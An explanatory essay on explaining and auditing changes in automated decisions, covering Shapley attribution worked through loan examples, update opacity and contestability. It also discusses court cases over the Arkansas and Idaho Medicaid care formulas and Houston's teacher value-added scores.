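# Explaining why automated decisions change: auditability in high-stakes settings

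## What it means to explain a change in automated decisions

Lenders, hospitals, employers and public agencies use automated systems to make or prepare decisions about people. Such a system uses a formula, a statistical model or a language model to turn facts about a person into a score or recommendation, then applies a rule to the result, such as a pass mark. Research on explaining these systems has mostly dealt with individual results, for example why an applicant got a particular score. But operators also retrain models on newer data, move pass marks and replace the software around the model, and the same person can then get a different answer to the same request.

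A *single-output explanation* is an account of why one version of a system gave one result for one input. An *explanation of a change* is an account of why results differ between two times, populations or versions of a system. Suppose a lender approved an applicant for a loan last year but refuses her this year, when her income is the same and her debts are slightly higher. The lender may well give her debts as the reason, but if it has changed its model since last year, the old model might still have approved her with her current debts. She can have a correct single-output explanation of each decision and still not know why the second differs from the first.

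### Where the change can come from

The most obvious explanation for a changed decision is a change in the person's data. Her circumstances may have changed, or only the record of them. For example, a lender that switches to another credit bureau may receive a different figure for the same debts. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a similar problem in a hospital, where new record-keeping software stores the same patient information in a different format and a diagnostic model misreads it.

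The people around her may have changed too. Hatherley imagines a hospital whose patients bring different illnesses after its district gentrifies, and a rare condition that far more people come forward with after a celebrity is diagnosed with it. Both are cases of *distribution shift*, in which the data a model receives, or the relationship between inputs and outcomes, differs from that in the data developers used to build it. Such a shift doesn't change the score a fixed formula gives a fixed input, but it affects her indirectly. If decisions depend on rank, as when a lender funds only the best thousand applications, stronger competitors push her down the list. More often, the model's accuracy falls and the operator retrains it.

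Retraining can change a model more than the operator intended. Small additions to the training data, or even a different order of the same data, can produce a substantially different model. When the old and new models disagree, the new one may be wrong.

The rest of the system around the model includes the cut-off that turns a score into an approval, the policy rules that override it, the code that prepares the inputs and, where a language model does the scoring, the *prompt*, the written instructions that accompany each case. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) consider changes to data pipelines, thresholds, software dependencies, interfaces and oversight procedures as well as changes to the model, because any of them can alter an output or how a user should interpret it.

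A *regime* is a period or setting in which the data, the rules and the decision system stay roughly the same. The regime changes when any of these changes substantially, which can be a matter of judgement. The boundaries are clear when a lender issues one new model each January. A system that retrains continuously on incoming data has no such boundaries, so an auditor has to pick two dates and compare the system as it stood on each. Two sites can also be in different regimes on the same day. For example, two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system but update it separately, using their own patients' data, may get different diagnoses from identical inputs.

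### What an auditor needs

A system is *auditable* if an outsider can use its records to reconstruct, test and challenge its decisions. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how the system works. An auditor who can rerun a neural network on old cases can test its decisions without understanding any of its parameters. A lender can publish a readable account of its model but keep no records that would let anyone check a particular refusal. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) proposes keeping records and logs so that reviewers can examine individual decisions as well as the whole process.

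To explain a change, the auditor needs records from both sides of it:

- the version of the model in force at each decision, together with the code that prepared its inputs;
- the inputs as the system received them at the time, which may differ from what the database shows now;
- the settings, including cut-offs, policy rules and any prompt;
- the dates on which each of these took effect;
- a working environment in which old versions still run.

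The last item makes *replay* possible, which means running an old case through a stored version of the system to see what that version would have decided. An organisation cannot do this if it overwrites its model at each update. It also cannot do this if it relies on a *served model*, which a provider runs and the organisation can only call by name, and the provider has withdrawn the old version. Verma and colleagues say that proprietary language models are hard to audit partly because providers restrict access and do not disclose training data. Systems that keep learning from their users are also harder to audit because they have no fixed, curated dataset to inspect.

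Reasons for a decision are worth less when an organisation writes them down late. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) holds that a reader with only the decision record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive it (or learn exactly why that is impossible) and challenge it. The record must also be true, and it should date from the decision itself, because a reader cannot tell an accurate account written afterwards from a rationalisation. The timing requirement is modelled on US administrative law, under which an agency may later elaborate on the reasons it gave but may not supply new ones.

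Automatic checks on the records help only a little. Brandes made 164 variants of three synthetic records, each with a single defect, and ran them through a format validator. It rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. A complete but false record passes these checks. This matters in practice because, in a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues who falsified records or adjusted their content or timing. Replay is a partial remedy because it compares the record with the stored system's behaviour, but it works only if the stored system is the one that was actually used.

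### One refusal, two models

Suppose the lender's old score was 2 × income − debt, the new score is 1.5 × income − 2 × debt, and an applicant needs at least 5 to pass. Last year the applicant had an income of 4 and a debt of 2, both in tens of thousands. This year her income is the same but her debt is 2.5, and her score has fallen from 6 to 1. An auditor with both models and both sets of data can also compute the score the old model would give her this year and the score the new model would have given her last year.

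| | Last year's data (4, 2) | This year's data (4, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6 (approved) | 5.5 (would pass) |
| New model | 2 (would fail) | 1 (refused) |

The old model gives 5.5 on this year's data, so it would still have approved her. The new model gives 2 on last year's data, so it would have refused her even then. Her extra debt doesn't change the decision under either model.

The five lost points are harder to divide. *Attribution* means dividing a result, or a change in a result, among the factors that produced it, and the answer here depends on which change the auditor makes first. If the auditor changes the applicant first, the score goes from 6 to 5.5 and then to 1, so the applicant accounts for −0.5 and the model for −4.5. If the auditor changes the model first, the score goes from 6 to 2 and then to 1, so the model accounts for −4 and the applicant for −1. Both splits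 add up to −5, but they differ because half a unit of debt lowers the score by 0.5 under the old model and by 1 under the new one. Nothing in the example makes one order more correct than the other.

The usual solution is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its players in game theory. It is a factor's contribution, averaged over every order in which one could change the factors. The applicant's share is the average of the two horizontal differences in the table, −0.5 and −1, which is −0.75. The model's share is the average of the two vertical differences, −4.5 and −4, which is −4.25. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, worked out this method for a change in one person's result.

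For a linear score the split can go further. Under the formulas of Budhathoki and colleagues, one multiplies each change in an input by the average of its old and new weights, and each change in a weight by the average of the old and new inputs:

- extra debt: 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.75
- lower weight on income: 4 × (−0.5) = −2
- heavier weight on debt: 2.25 × (−1) = −2.25

Debt accounts for three of the five lost points, but three quarters of that comes from the lender's new weighting of debt and only one quarter from her borrowing.

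The result also depends on whether the auditor divides the change in the score or the change in the decision. The averaging attributes 15 per cent of the fall in the score to the applicant. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the same averaging attributes the whole change in the decision to the model. Both figures are correct, but the letter she received was about the decision, so a lender that quoted the 15 per cent without saying that it refers to the score would mislead her.

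Other changes have no such clear answer. Suppose the lender had kept the old model and raised its pass mark from 5 to 6. Last year's score of 6 would still pass, and this year's 5.5 would have passed under the old mark, so neither the lower score nor the higher mark would have led to a refusal alone. The Shapley value assigns half to each, which is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it is more informative to say that the refusal required both changes.

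### More causes, and missing combinations

Banks face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, Mei and Lin (2026), risk modellers at JPMorgan Chase writing in a personal capacity, discuss forecasts of credit losses. Between two runs, the loan portfolio, economic scenario, models, business assumptions and managers' manual adjustments may all change. Practitioners often use "walk analysis": they replace one input at a time with its new value, rerun the forecast and attribute the resulting change to that input. The amounts always add up to the total difference between the runs, but each input's amount depends on the order of replacement, as in the loan example.

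Averaging over all orders removes that arbitrariness. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists the desirable properties of this average, called the Shapley value, including that the shares add up to the total and that a factor which never makes a difference gets zero. With *k* factors, there are 2 to the power *k* combinations of old and new, and all but the two real runs are hybrids. Five factors therefore require 30 hybrid runs, and ten require 1,022. Analysts can reduce the computation by sampling some of the orders at random, but this introduces sampling error.

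A more serious difficulty is that every hybrid must run and produce a meaningful result. A new model may need a data field that the old files lack, or a manual adjustment may make sense only under one economic scenario. Mei and Lin advise merging such factors into one, but then their effects cannot be separated. If the lender's new model used rent payments and nobody had collected them last year, the lower left cell of the table would stay empty. The auditor could still replay the old model on this year's data and report that it would have approved her, but could not compute the average over both orders.

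Averaging is not always necessary. Budhathoki and colleagues note that when the changes have a natural order, applying them once in that order is enough. They also describe a case in which averaging gives an odd answer. Suppose a model has one input, and both its weight and the person's value for it flip from +1 to −1. The output is 1 both times, and each factor gets a share of zero even though both changed. They call the case contrived, and it probably is, but it illustrates that an output can stay the same while the way it is produced changes.

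The main cause of an average change across a population can differ from the main cause of one person's change. Budhathoki and colleagues took survey data on 595 heads of US households and fitted one linear model of earnings for 1976 and another for 1982. Their method attributed about 76 per cent of the average rise in earnings to the change in the model and 24 per cent to changes in people's data. For the person whose earnings had risen most, changes in the data contributed more than the change in the model. This person had six more years of experience and had worked 50 weeks instead of 40. A lender that tells a refused applicant only how its new model affected average scores has therefore not yet explained her own result.

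### Why two explanations do not make one

The applicant could not have worked all this out from ordinary explanations of the two letters. One common form, the *counterfactual explanation*, describes how the result would differ if some of the inputs were different. Under the new model, she would pass with a debt of 0.5 instead of 2.5. This is correct, and useful if she means to apply again, but it also suggests that she has borrowed too much since last year, when the old model passed her with a debt of 2 and would have passed her with 2.5.

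Another common form of explanation lists how much each input contributed to the score. For the old letter, the list is income +8 and debt −2; for the new one, it is income +6 and debt −5. Income's contribution fell by two points although her income did not change. Debt's contribution fell by three, which combines the effects of her extra borrowing and the lender's heavier weighting. She could recover the weights by division in a score this simple, but not in a model with thousands of interacting parameters. Budhathoki and colleagues attribute this limitation to an assumption behind standard tools such as SHAP and LIME, which score the importance of each input to a prediction. These tools treat the model as fixed, so a change of model can never appear among the causes.

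Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, draws on the philosophy of explanation to argue that people who ask why something happened usually have a contrast in mind. Someone who asks why a program labelled a bird a crow rather than a magpie already knows that it is a bird, so mentioning its beak and feathers doesn't help. The answer should cite a difference between the two cases. Giving a complete explanation of each case would leave the questioner to search for that difference among everything the cases have in common.

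*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) builds the comparison from existing tools. It subtracts one version's feature contributions from another's on the same input, so that only the model differs. Hemmat and Fatemi tested this in 45 settings, covering five types of classifier, three standard datasets and three pairs of versions for each type. Some purely technical changes, such as a different search routine, left the ten leading features unchanged, as they should. After a more basic change to one classifier on breast-cancer data, the size of the shift in contributions had a correlation of 0.998 with the size of the change in output, but the summed shifts missed the actual change by an average of 6.6 units of score. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the average miss was 29.6. The method can show that a new version relies on different features, but it is a poor basis for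 saying how much each feature changed the score, and Hemmat and Fatemi include the error measure to warn against that reading.

Rules and verbal descriptions are other ways to compare versions. In one experiment, *ReasonX* (2026) splits a dataset on adult incomes in two and trains a small decision tree on each half, as a stand-in for retraining. For the same person, some of the rules about what would have changed the first tree's prediction no longer fully hold for the second. Advice to a refused applicant may therefore no longer apply after the next update. *VERBA* (2025) uses language models to describe how the decision boundaries of two models differ, including the ranges of values in which their outputs diverge. Such comparisons describe how the model changed, but not how much of the applicant's lower score comes from her own data.

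### Update opacity

Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where experts cannot say, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. He treats it as a subtype of inference opacity, the inability to say why a model gives the output it does. Update opacity concerns the relation between versions rather than one version at one time.

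Hatherley worries most about users who know a system well. A doctor learns over months when to rely on a diagnostic tool and when to overrule it. An update makes that knowledge out of date, and a doctor who sees a changed recommendation cannot tell whether it is better or worse. Hatherley cites earlier experiments in which the joint performance of people and systems dropped sharply after updates, until users relearned what to expect. Ferrario and Hatherley add that users may not understand a change even when the model is not opaque, because nobody recorded the change, the record is in another department, or it is too long and technical for a clinician to read during acute care. They propose telling users only about changes that cross set thresholds.

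The user wants to know why this year's version of the system refused her when last year's version approved her. Hatherley calls this a *bi-factual* question, one that contrasts two things that both happened. A counterfactual question contrasts what happened with something that did not, such as why the system refused her rather than approved her. Hatherley takes the distinction from Miller, who built on the philosopher Ylikoski's argument that contrasts with an imagined alternative differ from contrasts between two actual events. Miller at first called bi-factual questions "congruent" and gave an updated model as one example. Hatherley argues that counterfactual explanations can reduce inference opacity but not update opacity.

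Hatherley considers three purpose-built remedies and finds all of them inadequate. Developers could build tools that answer bi-factual questions, but these would only approximate the change in a model's reasoning, and a plausible approximation can make users overconfident. They could issue an "update card" with each new version, listing changes in performance, training data and known biases. Issuing cards becomes impractical if updates arrive every other day, and the cards describe the model in general rather than the reasons for a changed output. Developers could also require each update to have a high compatibility score, which measures how far the new version stays correct where the old one was, but this requirement tends to reduce the gains from updating. Hatherley thinks that until something better exists, models that people can read directly may often be the best choice where the stakes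 are high.

His objection to bi-factual explanations holds for tools that infer a model's reasoning from outside, but not for the split between the applicant and the model in the loan example, which requires only four runs of the real models and some subtraction. If a neural network replaced the new formula, an auditor could still compute the model's share of the change, but would have no readable weights to explain it. Even with readable weights, an auditor cannot tell from the arithmetic why the lender now counts debt twice as heavily. Finding out requires examining the training data or asking the people who chose the new formula.

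### The double-standard objection

Human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone why, and many doctors never learn why the medical guidelines they follow have changed. One could therefore object to demanding more of a machine. This objection is part of a wider dispute. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report that some critics think a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a standard that service industries, public policy and even good science do not meet. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, likewise complains that writers on opaque AI overlook how much its opacity resembles that of humans.

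Hatherley replies that unexplained changes do harm wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent and unexplained changes to the guidance on protective equipment left health workers confused and distrustful. He also describes how human experts differ from automated systems. An expert can answer questions about a change of mind. Learning a little more rarely overturns an expert's judgement of familiar cases, but a small update can reverse a model's output on them. People also tend to defer to automated advice, and one system may affect millions of decisions, while an expert affects relatively few.

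The argument that experts can answer questions is weaker than it seems, because a loan officer who explains a reversal a year later may be rationalising. Courts distrust late explanations from public agencies for the same reason. Scale is a better argument. A lender can also run last year's model on this year's file if it has stored the model, but it can't recover how a loan officer would have judged that file a year ago. Requiring replay for machines and not for people is a different standard, but hardly an unfair one, since only machines can meet it.

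### Detecting, attributing and justifying

Showing that the lender's new model caused the refusal does not show that the refusal was wrong. To *detect* a change is to establish that comparable cases now get different results. To *attribute* it is to divide the difference among its causes. To *justify* it is to give reasons why the new result is acceptable, for instance that the new model predicts repayment better and weighs debt lawfully. Each task requires different evidence. An outsider can detect a change by submitting the same application every month, without access to the model. Attribution requires stored versions and replay. Justification requires evidence about accuracy, law and authority, which replay cannot produce. An organisation can therefore know that its approvals have dropped without being able to say why, or trace the drop to a new model that it cannot defend.

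*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) distinguishes explaining an outcome from justifying the decision, and adds that decision makers and the people they decide about may disagree on what counts as a useful justification. For Huang and Grote, justification concerns the use of a model for everyone, and its developers and operators bear the burden of proof. They distinguish justification from *recourse*, which helps a person get a better decision next time, and from *contestability*, which gives a person grounds to demand that the organisation revoke a decision it has already made. The person contesting a decision has to find the error, and counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

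Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that standard explanations, even combined with sound intuitions about lending, show at most that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case. They identify evidence that, by the lender's own principles, should give stronger grounds for contesting the decision: a wrong input whose correction would reverse it, additional facts about the applicant that would override it, or conflicting predictions from models with equal empirical and theoretical support.

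The loan applicant has a conflict of predictions, since the old model would approve her today. This helps her if the two models predict repayment equally well among current borrowers, because the lender then has little reason to prefer the one that refuses her. If the new model is clearly better, last year's approval does little to support her case. Correcting her file would not get her approved, because even with her debt back at 2, the new model gives her a score of 2 and refuses her. She has to challenge the lender's reasons for the new weights.

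## Public decisions by formula: home care in Arkansas and Idaho, teacher ratings in Houston

The lender's score in the loan example was simple enough to work out by hand. Public agencies in the United States have used formulas not much more complicated than that score to set home care hours and budgets for disabled people. When the agencies introduced or changed these formulas, many people got much less than before and could not find out why.

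The care programmes are part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, which the states run under federal rules. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take away property without *due process*, meaning a fair procedure, and courts count a benefit that someone already receives as property. The Constitution therefore requires agencies that reduce a benefit to give the recipient an explanation, whereas lenders' duty to give reasons for refusals and the EU's right to an explanation come from legislation.

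### Arkansas: fixed groups in place of nurses' judgement

In 2013 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an electronic questionnaire, ArPath, to determine who was eligible for home care. Nurses still decided how many hours each person got, commonly up to 56 a week according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. In January 2016 the department merged two programmes into one, ARChoices, and began calculating the hours from the questionnaire using Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs.

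An assessor asks, for example, whether the person needs help with eating or using the bathroom. The RUGs software combines the answers with the medical diagnosis to place the person in a group, which determines their hours of care. The *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* reported that most recipients could get fewer than 40 hours a week, with more for those who met special criteria. Nurses could no longer adjust the result.

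Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of care. The new method gave her fewer, although her needs had not changed, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning's summary of *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Seven recipients sued in January 2017. They said their hours had been cut by an average of 43 per cent, according to the summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* on the legal website Justia. They described going without food, lying in soiled clothes and missing treatments.

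If a recipient's questionnaire answers stayed the same, the new method accounts for her whole loss. If they changed, it is harder to divide the loss between the method and the answers, because a nurse's judgement can't be replayed. But before switching, the department could have run the RUGs software on the answers it already held and counted how many recipients would gain and how many would lose.

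Officials said little about why individual people lost hours. A spokesperson said the department had expected some people's hours to change because the new assessment was "much more objective", according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a 2018 article reposted by IHPI, the University of Michigan's health policy institute. Objectivity may be a reason to adopt a formula, but it does not explain why the formula gave a particular person fewer hours rather than more. Officials also said that a substantial percentage of people had gained hours. Recipients replied that the state could not produce data on either the increases or the cuts.

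The same article quotes Brant Fries, a Michigan professor who designs such systems, who called the way Arkansas introduced the method "really stupid". He advises states to leave existing recipients on their old terms or adjust their care gradually, and to give staff some room to change the results. He is less worried that few people can understand the calculation, and points out that his washing machine isn't simple either. But an owner can tell when a washing machine isn't working, while recipients had no comparable way to check their hours. During the litigation, advocates discovered that the vendor's software did not properly account for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, as The Markup (2020) reported.

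With a written specification and test cases that included people with diabetes and cerebral palsy, the department could have compared the software's results with the intended ones and found this fault before anyone lost care. Removing nurses' discretion and switching suddenly were policy choices. The department says the federal government approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, while the recipients' lawyer argued that federal regulations do not require an algorithm.

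### What the Arkansas courts decided

The state courts stopped the system because the department had not given adequate public notice of the new rule, which Arkansas law requires. The department had published a notice about the merged programme, but in May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that it failed to mention the specific nature and significance of the change in assessment method. The Arkansas Supreme Court had already upheld a temporary order on similar grounds in 2017. These rulings enforced the public's right to advance notice, but they did not entitle Dobbs to an explanation of why her own hours were cut.

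A defect in the notice is also easy to repair. In the same week, the department proposed an emergency rule and legislators approved it, according to the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*'s *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The rule used the same method. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019, finding that the department had properly adopted the emergency rule, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Griffen had also ordered the department to publish how many people its nurses had assessed each month before 2016, but those counts do not show how anyone's hours changed.

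A federal case did address the letters to individuals. TechTonic Justice (2025), an advocacy group on the recipients' side, says that a three-day trial improved the information people received throughout the system, so that they could better challenge their cuts, and that the legislature eventually told the state to get rid of the method. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the same group's account of 2019 to 2023, the replacement was technically simpler but found 30 per cent of the people in the programme ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal.

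In 2026 the department proposed returning some of the work to nurses in a different programme, which covers personal care under the regular state Medicaid plan. Its draft *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* drops the single assessment tool and assigns assessments to registered nurses.

### Idaho: a formula that changed in July 2011

Idaho's care budgets closely resemble the loan example because they came from a formula that adds up weighted answers, and the weights changed on a known date. The state runs a programme for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for institutional care. Each year an assessor fills in an inventory of a participant's needs, and software called the budget tool converts the inventory into a dollar limit on that person's services.

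The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described the calculation in its 2016 ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Everyone starts from the same amount, called the *constant*, and the tool adds or subtracts a sum for each answer. One plaintiff, K.C., started from $24,476.75 in 2011. The tool subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before the remaining items.

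In July 2011 Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare changed the weights and removed some questions from the calculation, including whether a person needed help with mobility. It also added living situation and cut the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). For K.C., the lower constant meant a loss of $30,488.90, of which her living situation restored $8,881.87. These two changes alone would have cost her $21,607.03 without any change in her needs, though the effect on her total budget also depends on the other weights.

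Many participants' budgets fell that autumn, some by as much as 42 per cent. The department sent each participant a letter with a dollar amount and a sentence explaining that it had used the needs inventory and a review of the case file. When people asked how the calculation worked, the state declined to disclose the formula and called it a trade secret, although it had built the tool itself.

The department had the old and new weights and the participants' assessments, so a lack of records was not the main obstacle. Unless the earlier assessments lacked an entry for living situation, the department could have run both formulas on both years' answers, as in the loan example, and told each participant how much of the cut came from the new formula.

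### What a notice of reduction must explain

The Ninth Circuit first found that the participants had property to lose, because Idaho law entitled them to covered services up to the value of their budgets. The department argued that nobody could expect a budget to last beyond a year, because it reassessed everyone annually. The judges replied that a procedure for changing a benefit doesn't define the benefit itself. The department also pointed out that participants could win the money back on appeal, but the judges thought it illogical that having a right to a hearing would take away their right to the notice they needed to prepare for it.

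Due process requires a notice to give the agency's reason "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense". The 2011 letters fell short because they did not specify why the budgets had decreased. Medicaid regulations separately require a notice to state the reasons for a reduction. The Ninth Circuit was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that the participants were likely to win on these points.

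Under the court's reasoning, the agency has to explain why a budget changed, because the reduction is what it must defend. A new applicant who receives the same budget has no earlier one to compare it with. In 2012, the department proposed a better letter, which described in general terms how the tool worked and enclosed a copy of the participant's own calculation and inventory. As an explanation of a single budget, the letter was nearly complete, since a reader could check how each answer raised or lowered the total. The district court rejected it because it did not explain why the budget had changed.

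In 2014 the same court rejected a second proposal, which listed factors that might have affected a budget. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* reported the judge's objection that the proposal did not explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget". The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represented the participants.

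The third proposal was a form with boxes for the assessor to tick. One box meant that the participant's answers had changed since last year, and another that the assessor had "observed or verified" the change. In 2016 the court was satisfied with the form for observed changes, because if an assessor saw that a man now spoke and dressed better and wrote this down, the man would know what to dispute. But an assessor who relied on someone else's comments could tick "verified" without explaining anything. The court rejected the form and suggested a separate box for verified changes, with a required explanation.

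Even the corrected form would have served the people of 2011 poorly. Its questions are about changes in the participant, so a new formula fits only under "other changes". The department gave six examples of when an assessor would need to use "other", such as when the assessor's observations contradict a relative's answers, but none involved a change in the budget tool. An assessor may not even know that the department has altered a weight, so whoever changed the formula would have to explain it.

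### The data behind the Idaho tool

Even an exact account of the new weights would not have justified them, because the data behind them were flawed. The department started with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems. One record contained a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, about a fifth of the original number. Nobody found out at the time why the other 265 had failed, but a later analysis showed that crucial assessment data were missing.

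The department replied that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. Significance doesn't help much if the surviving records differ from the lost ones, and the region around the town of Caldwell was substantially under-represented. The department's own analyst attributed this to a change in record-keeping there. The court added that so many known errors suggested there were others not yet found.

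The department estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little. It argued in its defence that the average participant spent less than the approved budget, but hundreds of people could still have had too little. When staff still reviewed contested budgets by hand, they raised 62 per cent of them. That figure probably overstates the error rate among all budgets, since people with adequate budgets had less reason to ask for a review. The department knew that it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. A manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the case.

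The court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of property, and ordered a plan for improving and regularly testing it. Better record-keeping would have prevented much of this trouble, but it would not have fixed the appeals. People had to show that a cut threatened their "health and safety", although no written standard defined the phrase, and hearing officers could not raise a budget themselves. Richard Eppink, the participants' lawyer, recalled officers saying they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the tool's result.

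The assessor scored each participant's abilities and behaviour in a booklet of about 20 pages, copied the scores onto worksheets by hand and entered the totals into the software. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let people look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing, because the publisher held the copyright and wanted the questions kept confidential. The court found that these restrictions violated due process, and suggested using protective orders and limiting access to the necessary pages.

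The participants did gain access to the formula. In June 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave them the right to inspect and copy the state's budget-setting data, unaltered and unredacted except to protect identities or legal privilege. A settlement later that year required a new system. In 2023 the state was considering a different assessment tool, whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual, and the state asked the court for permission to withhold the manual. A magistrate judge called this "antithetical to principles of due process", according to the ACLU of Idaho. The ACLU says that Idaho has still not introduced a fair system, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

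### Houston: scores that depend on everyone else's

In Arkansas and Idaho, a person's result depended on their own answers and the formula. In Houston, a teacher's score depended partly on other teachers' pupils. From 2011 to 2015, the school district rated teachers with a *value-added model*, a statistical estimate of how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress in standardised tests. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a product called EVAAS.

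The calculation is complicated, but it broadly compares the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. Suppose there are only three classes, which gain 10, 12 and 14 points, and a teacher's score is her class's gain minus the average gain. The average is 12, so the second teacher scores 0. If the third class's gain is later corrected to 17, the average rises to 13 and the second teacher's score drops to −1, although her own class's gain has not changed.

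The real scores depended on one another in a similar way, so a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others. When teachers asked why the district would not recalculate a wrong score, they learned that it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's report. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas called this a "house-of-cards fragility" in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

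A small error could change a teacher's rating. SAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The district regarded teachers with a result below −2.00 as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of them. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but the two fell into different categories.

The district could not have explained a changed score either. SAS kept its programs secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor hired anyone to check them. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores.

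Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. A general description of the test was not enough, because the controllers needed to check the evidence themselves. Smith thought the teachers were entitled to do the same. He agreed that due process did not force SAS to publish its trade secrets, but thought a public agency had to give up a policy of using a secret algorithm if the policy violated its employees' rights.

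The judge allowed the teachers' procedural claim to proceed but did not finally decide it. He dismissed their claim that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for decisions, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The district therefore faced a stricter constitutional test on whether teachers could check their scores than on whether the scores measured good teaching.

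The district and the union settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the use of value-added scores to dismiss teachers in Houston, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standards. Better records in the district's files would not have solved the problem, because SAS had the programs and the data, and the district had agreed to a contract that kept it from checking them. An independent auditor under a duty of confidentiality could have rerun the analysis with and without a correction. This would have shown a teacher why her score had moved while keeping other pupils' results from her. The district would still have had to pay for the reruns and accept the corrected scores.

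### Medicaid eligibility systems in 2025 and 2026

States also use software to decide who qualifies for Medicaid at all. In the mid-2000s, programmers entered more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, and pregnant women were among those it wrongly refused. Replaying a decision would not expose such an error by itself, because the stored program would repeat the same wrong answer. An auditor would have to compare each coded rule with the law it was supposed to implement, and know who had entered it and when.

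In 2025, Michigan refused Marie Noon Medicaid because of an error in its benefits system, although she was eligible. It took her months to get the decision reversed. Noon is a former bank manager who describes herself as "tech-savvy", yet she wanted to give up several times. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, report that changes to comply with President Trump's 2025 tax and domestic policy law are now flooding such systems. Noon's case alone can't be used to estimate how many errors the new rules will cause.

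The new rules will also make refusals harder to explain. A person may lose coverage in 2027 because her income changed, because she no longer qualifies under the new law, or because the state programmed the law incorrectly. She can contest a programming error, but if the law excludes her, accurate records will only confirm that she doesn't qualify.

The law includes a work requirement for many adults, which states generally have to introduce by January 2027. Arkansas tried one in 2018, and more than 18,000 people lost coverage (Musumeci, 2019, *Disability and Technical Issues Were Key Barriers*). The state had safeguards for people with disabilities and for those who worked enough hours but struggled with the monthly reports. If someone who worked enough hours failed to file a report, the system had no record of her work. Rerunning her case on the stored data would end her coverage again,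 so an auditor would need evidence from outside the system, such as her payslips.

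## Credit scoring: tracing a shift in loan approvals to its causes

A lender that scores thousands of applicants often first notices a change in its totals. Suppose it approved 60 per cent of applicants last year and 44 per cent this year, using the same model and the same pass mark. Either the applicants or the records about them must have changed. Even a correct reason for every refusal, such as a short credit history, would not explain why the approval rate fell.

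### The same model, different applicants

Suppose that the share of applicants with a short credit history has risen from 20 to 60 per cent, and that their approval rate has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent. Everyone else's approval rate is still 65 per cent. The overall rate was 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 65 = 60 per cent last year, and it is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 65 = 44 per cent this year. To separate the two changes, the lender can work out what the overall rate would be if only one of them had happened.

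| | Old mix (20% short history) | New mix (60% short history) |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate for short histories (40%) | 60% | 50% |
| New rate for short histories (30%) | 58% | 44% |

The new mix reduces approvals by 10 points at the old rate and by 14 at the new one. The lower rate reduces them by 2 points with the old mix and by 6 with the new one. The Shapley value averages each effect over the two orders in which the changes can be made, so it assigns −12 points to the mix and −4 to the lower rate.

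The lender bears some responsibility for the 12 points, because the change in mix matters only because the model approves people with short histories less often. If both groups had the same approval rate, a change in the mix would not affect the overall rate. The split can't show whether the model is right to treat a short history as a risk, since that depends on who repays.

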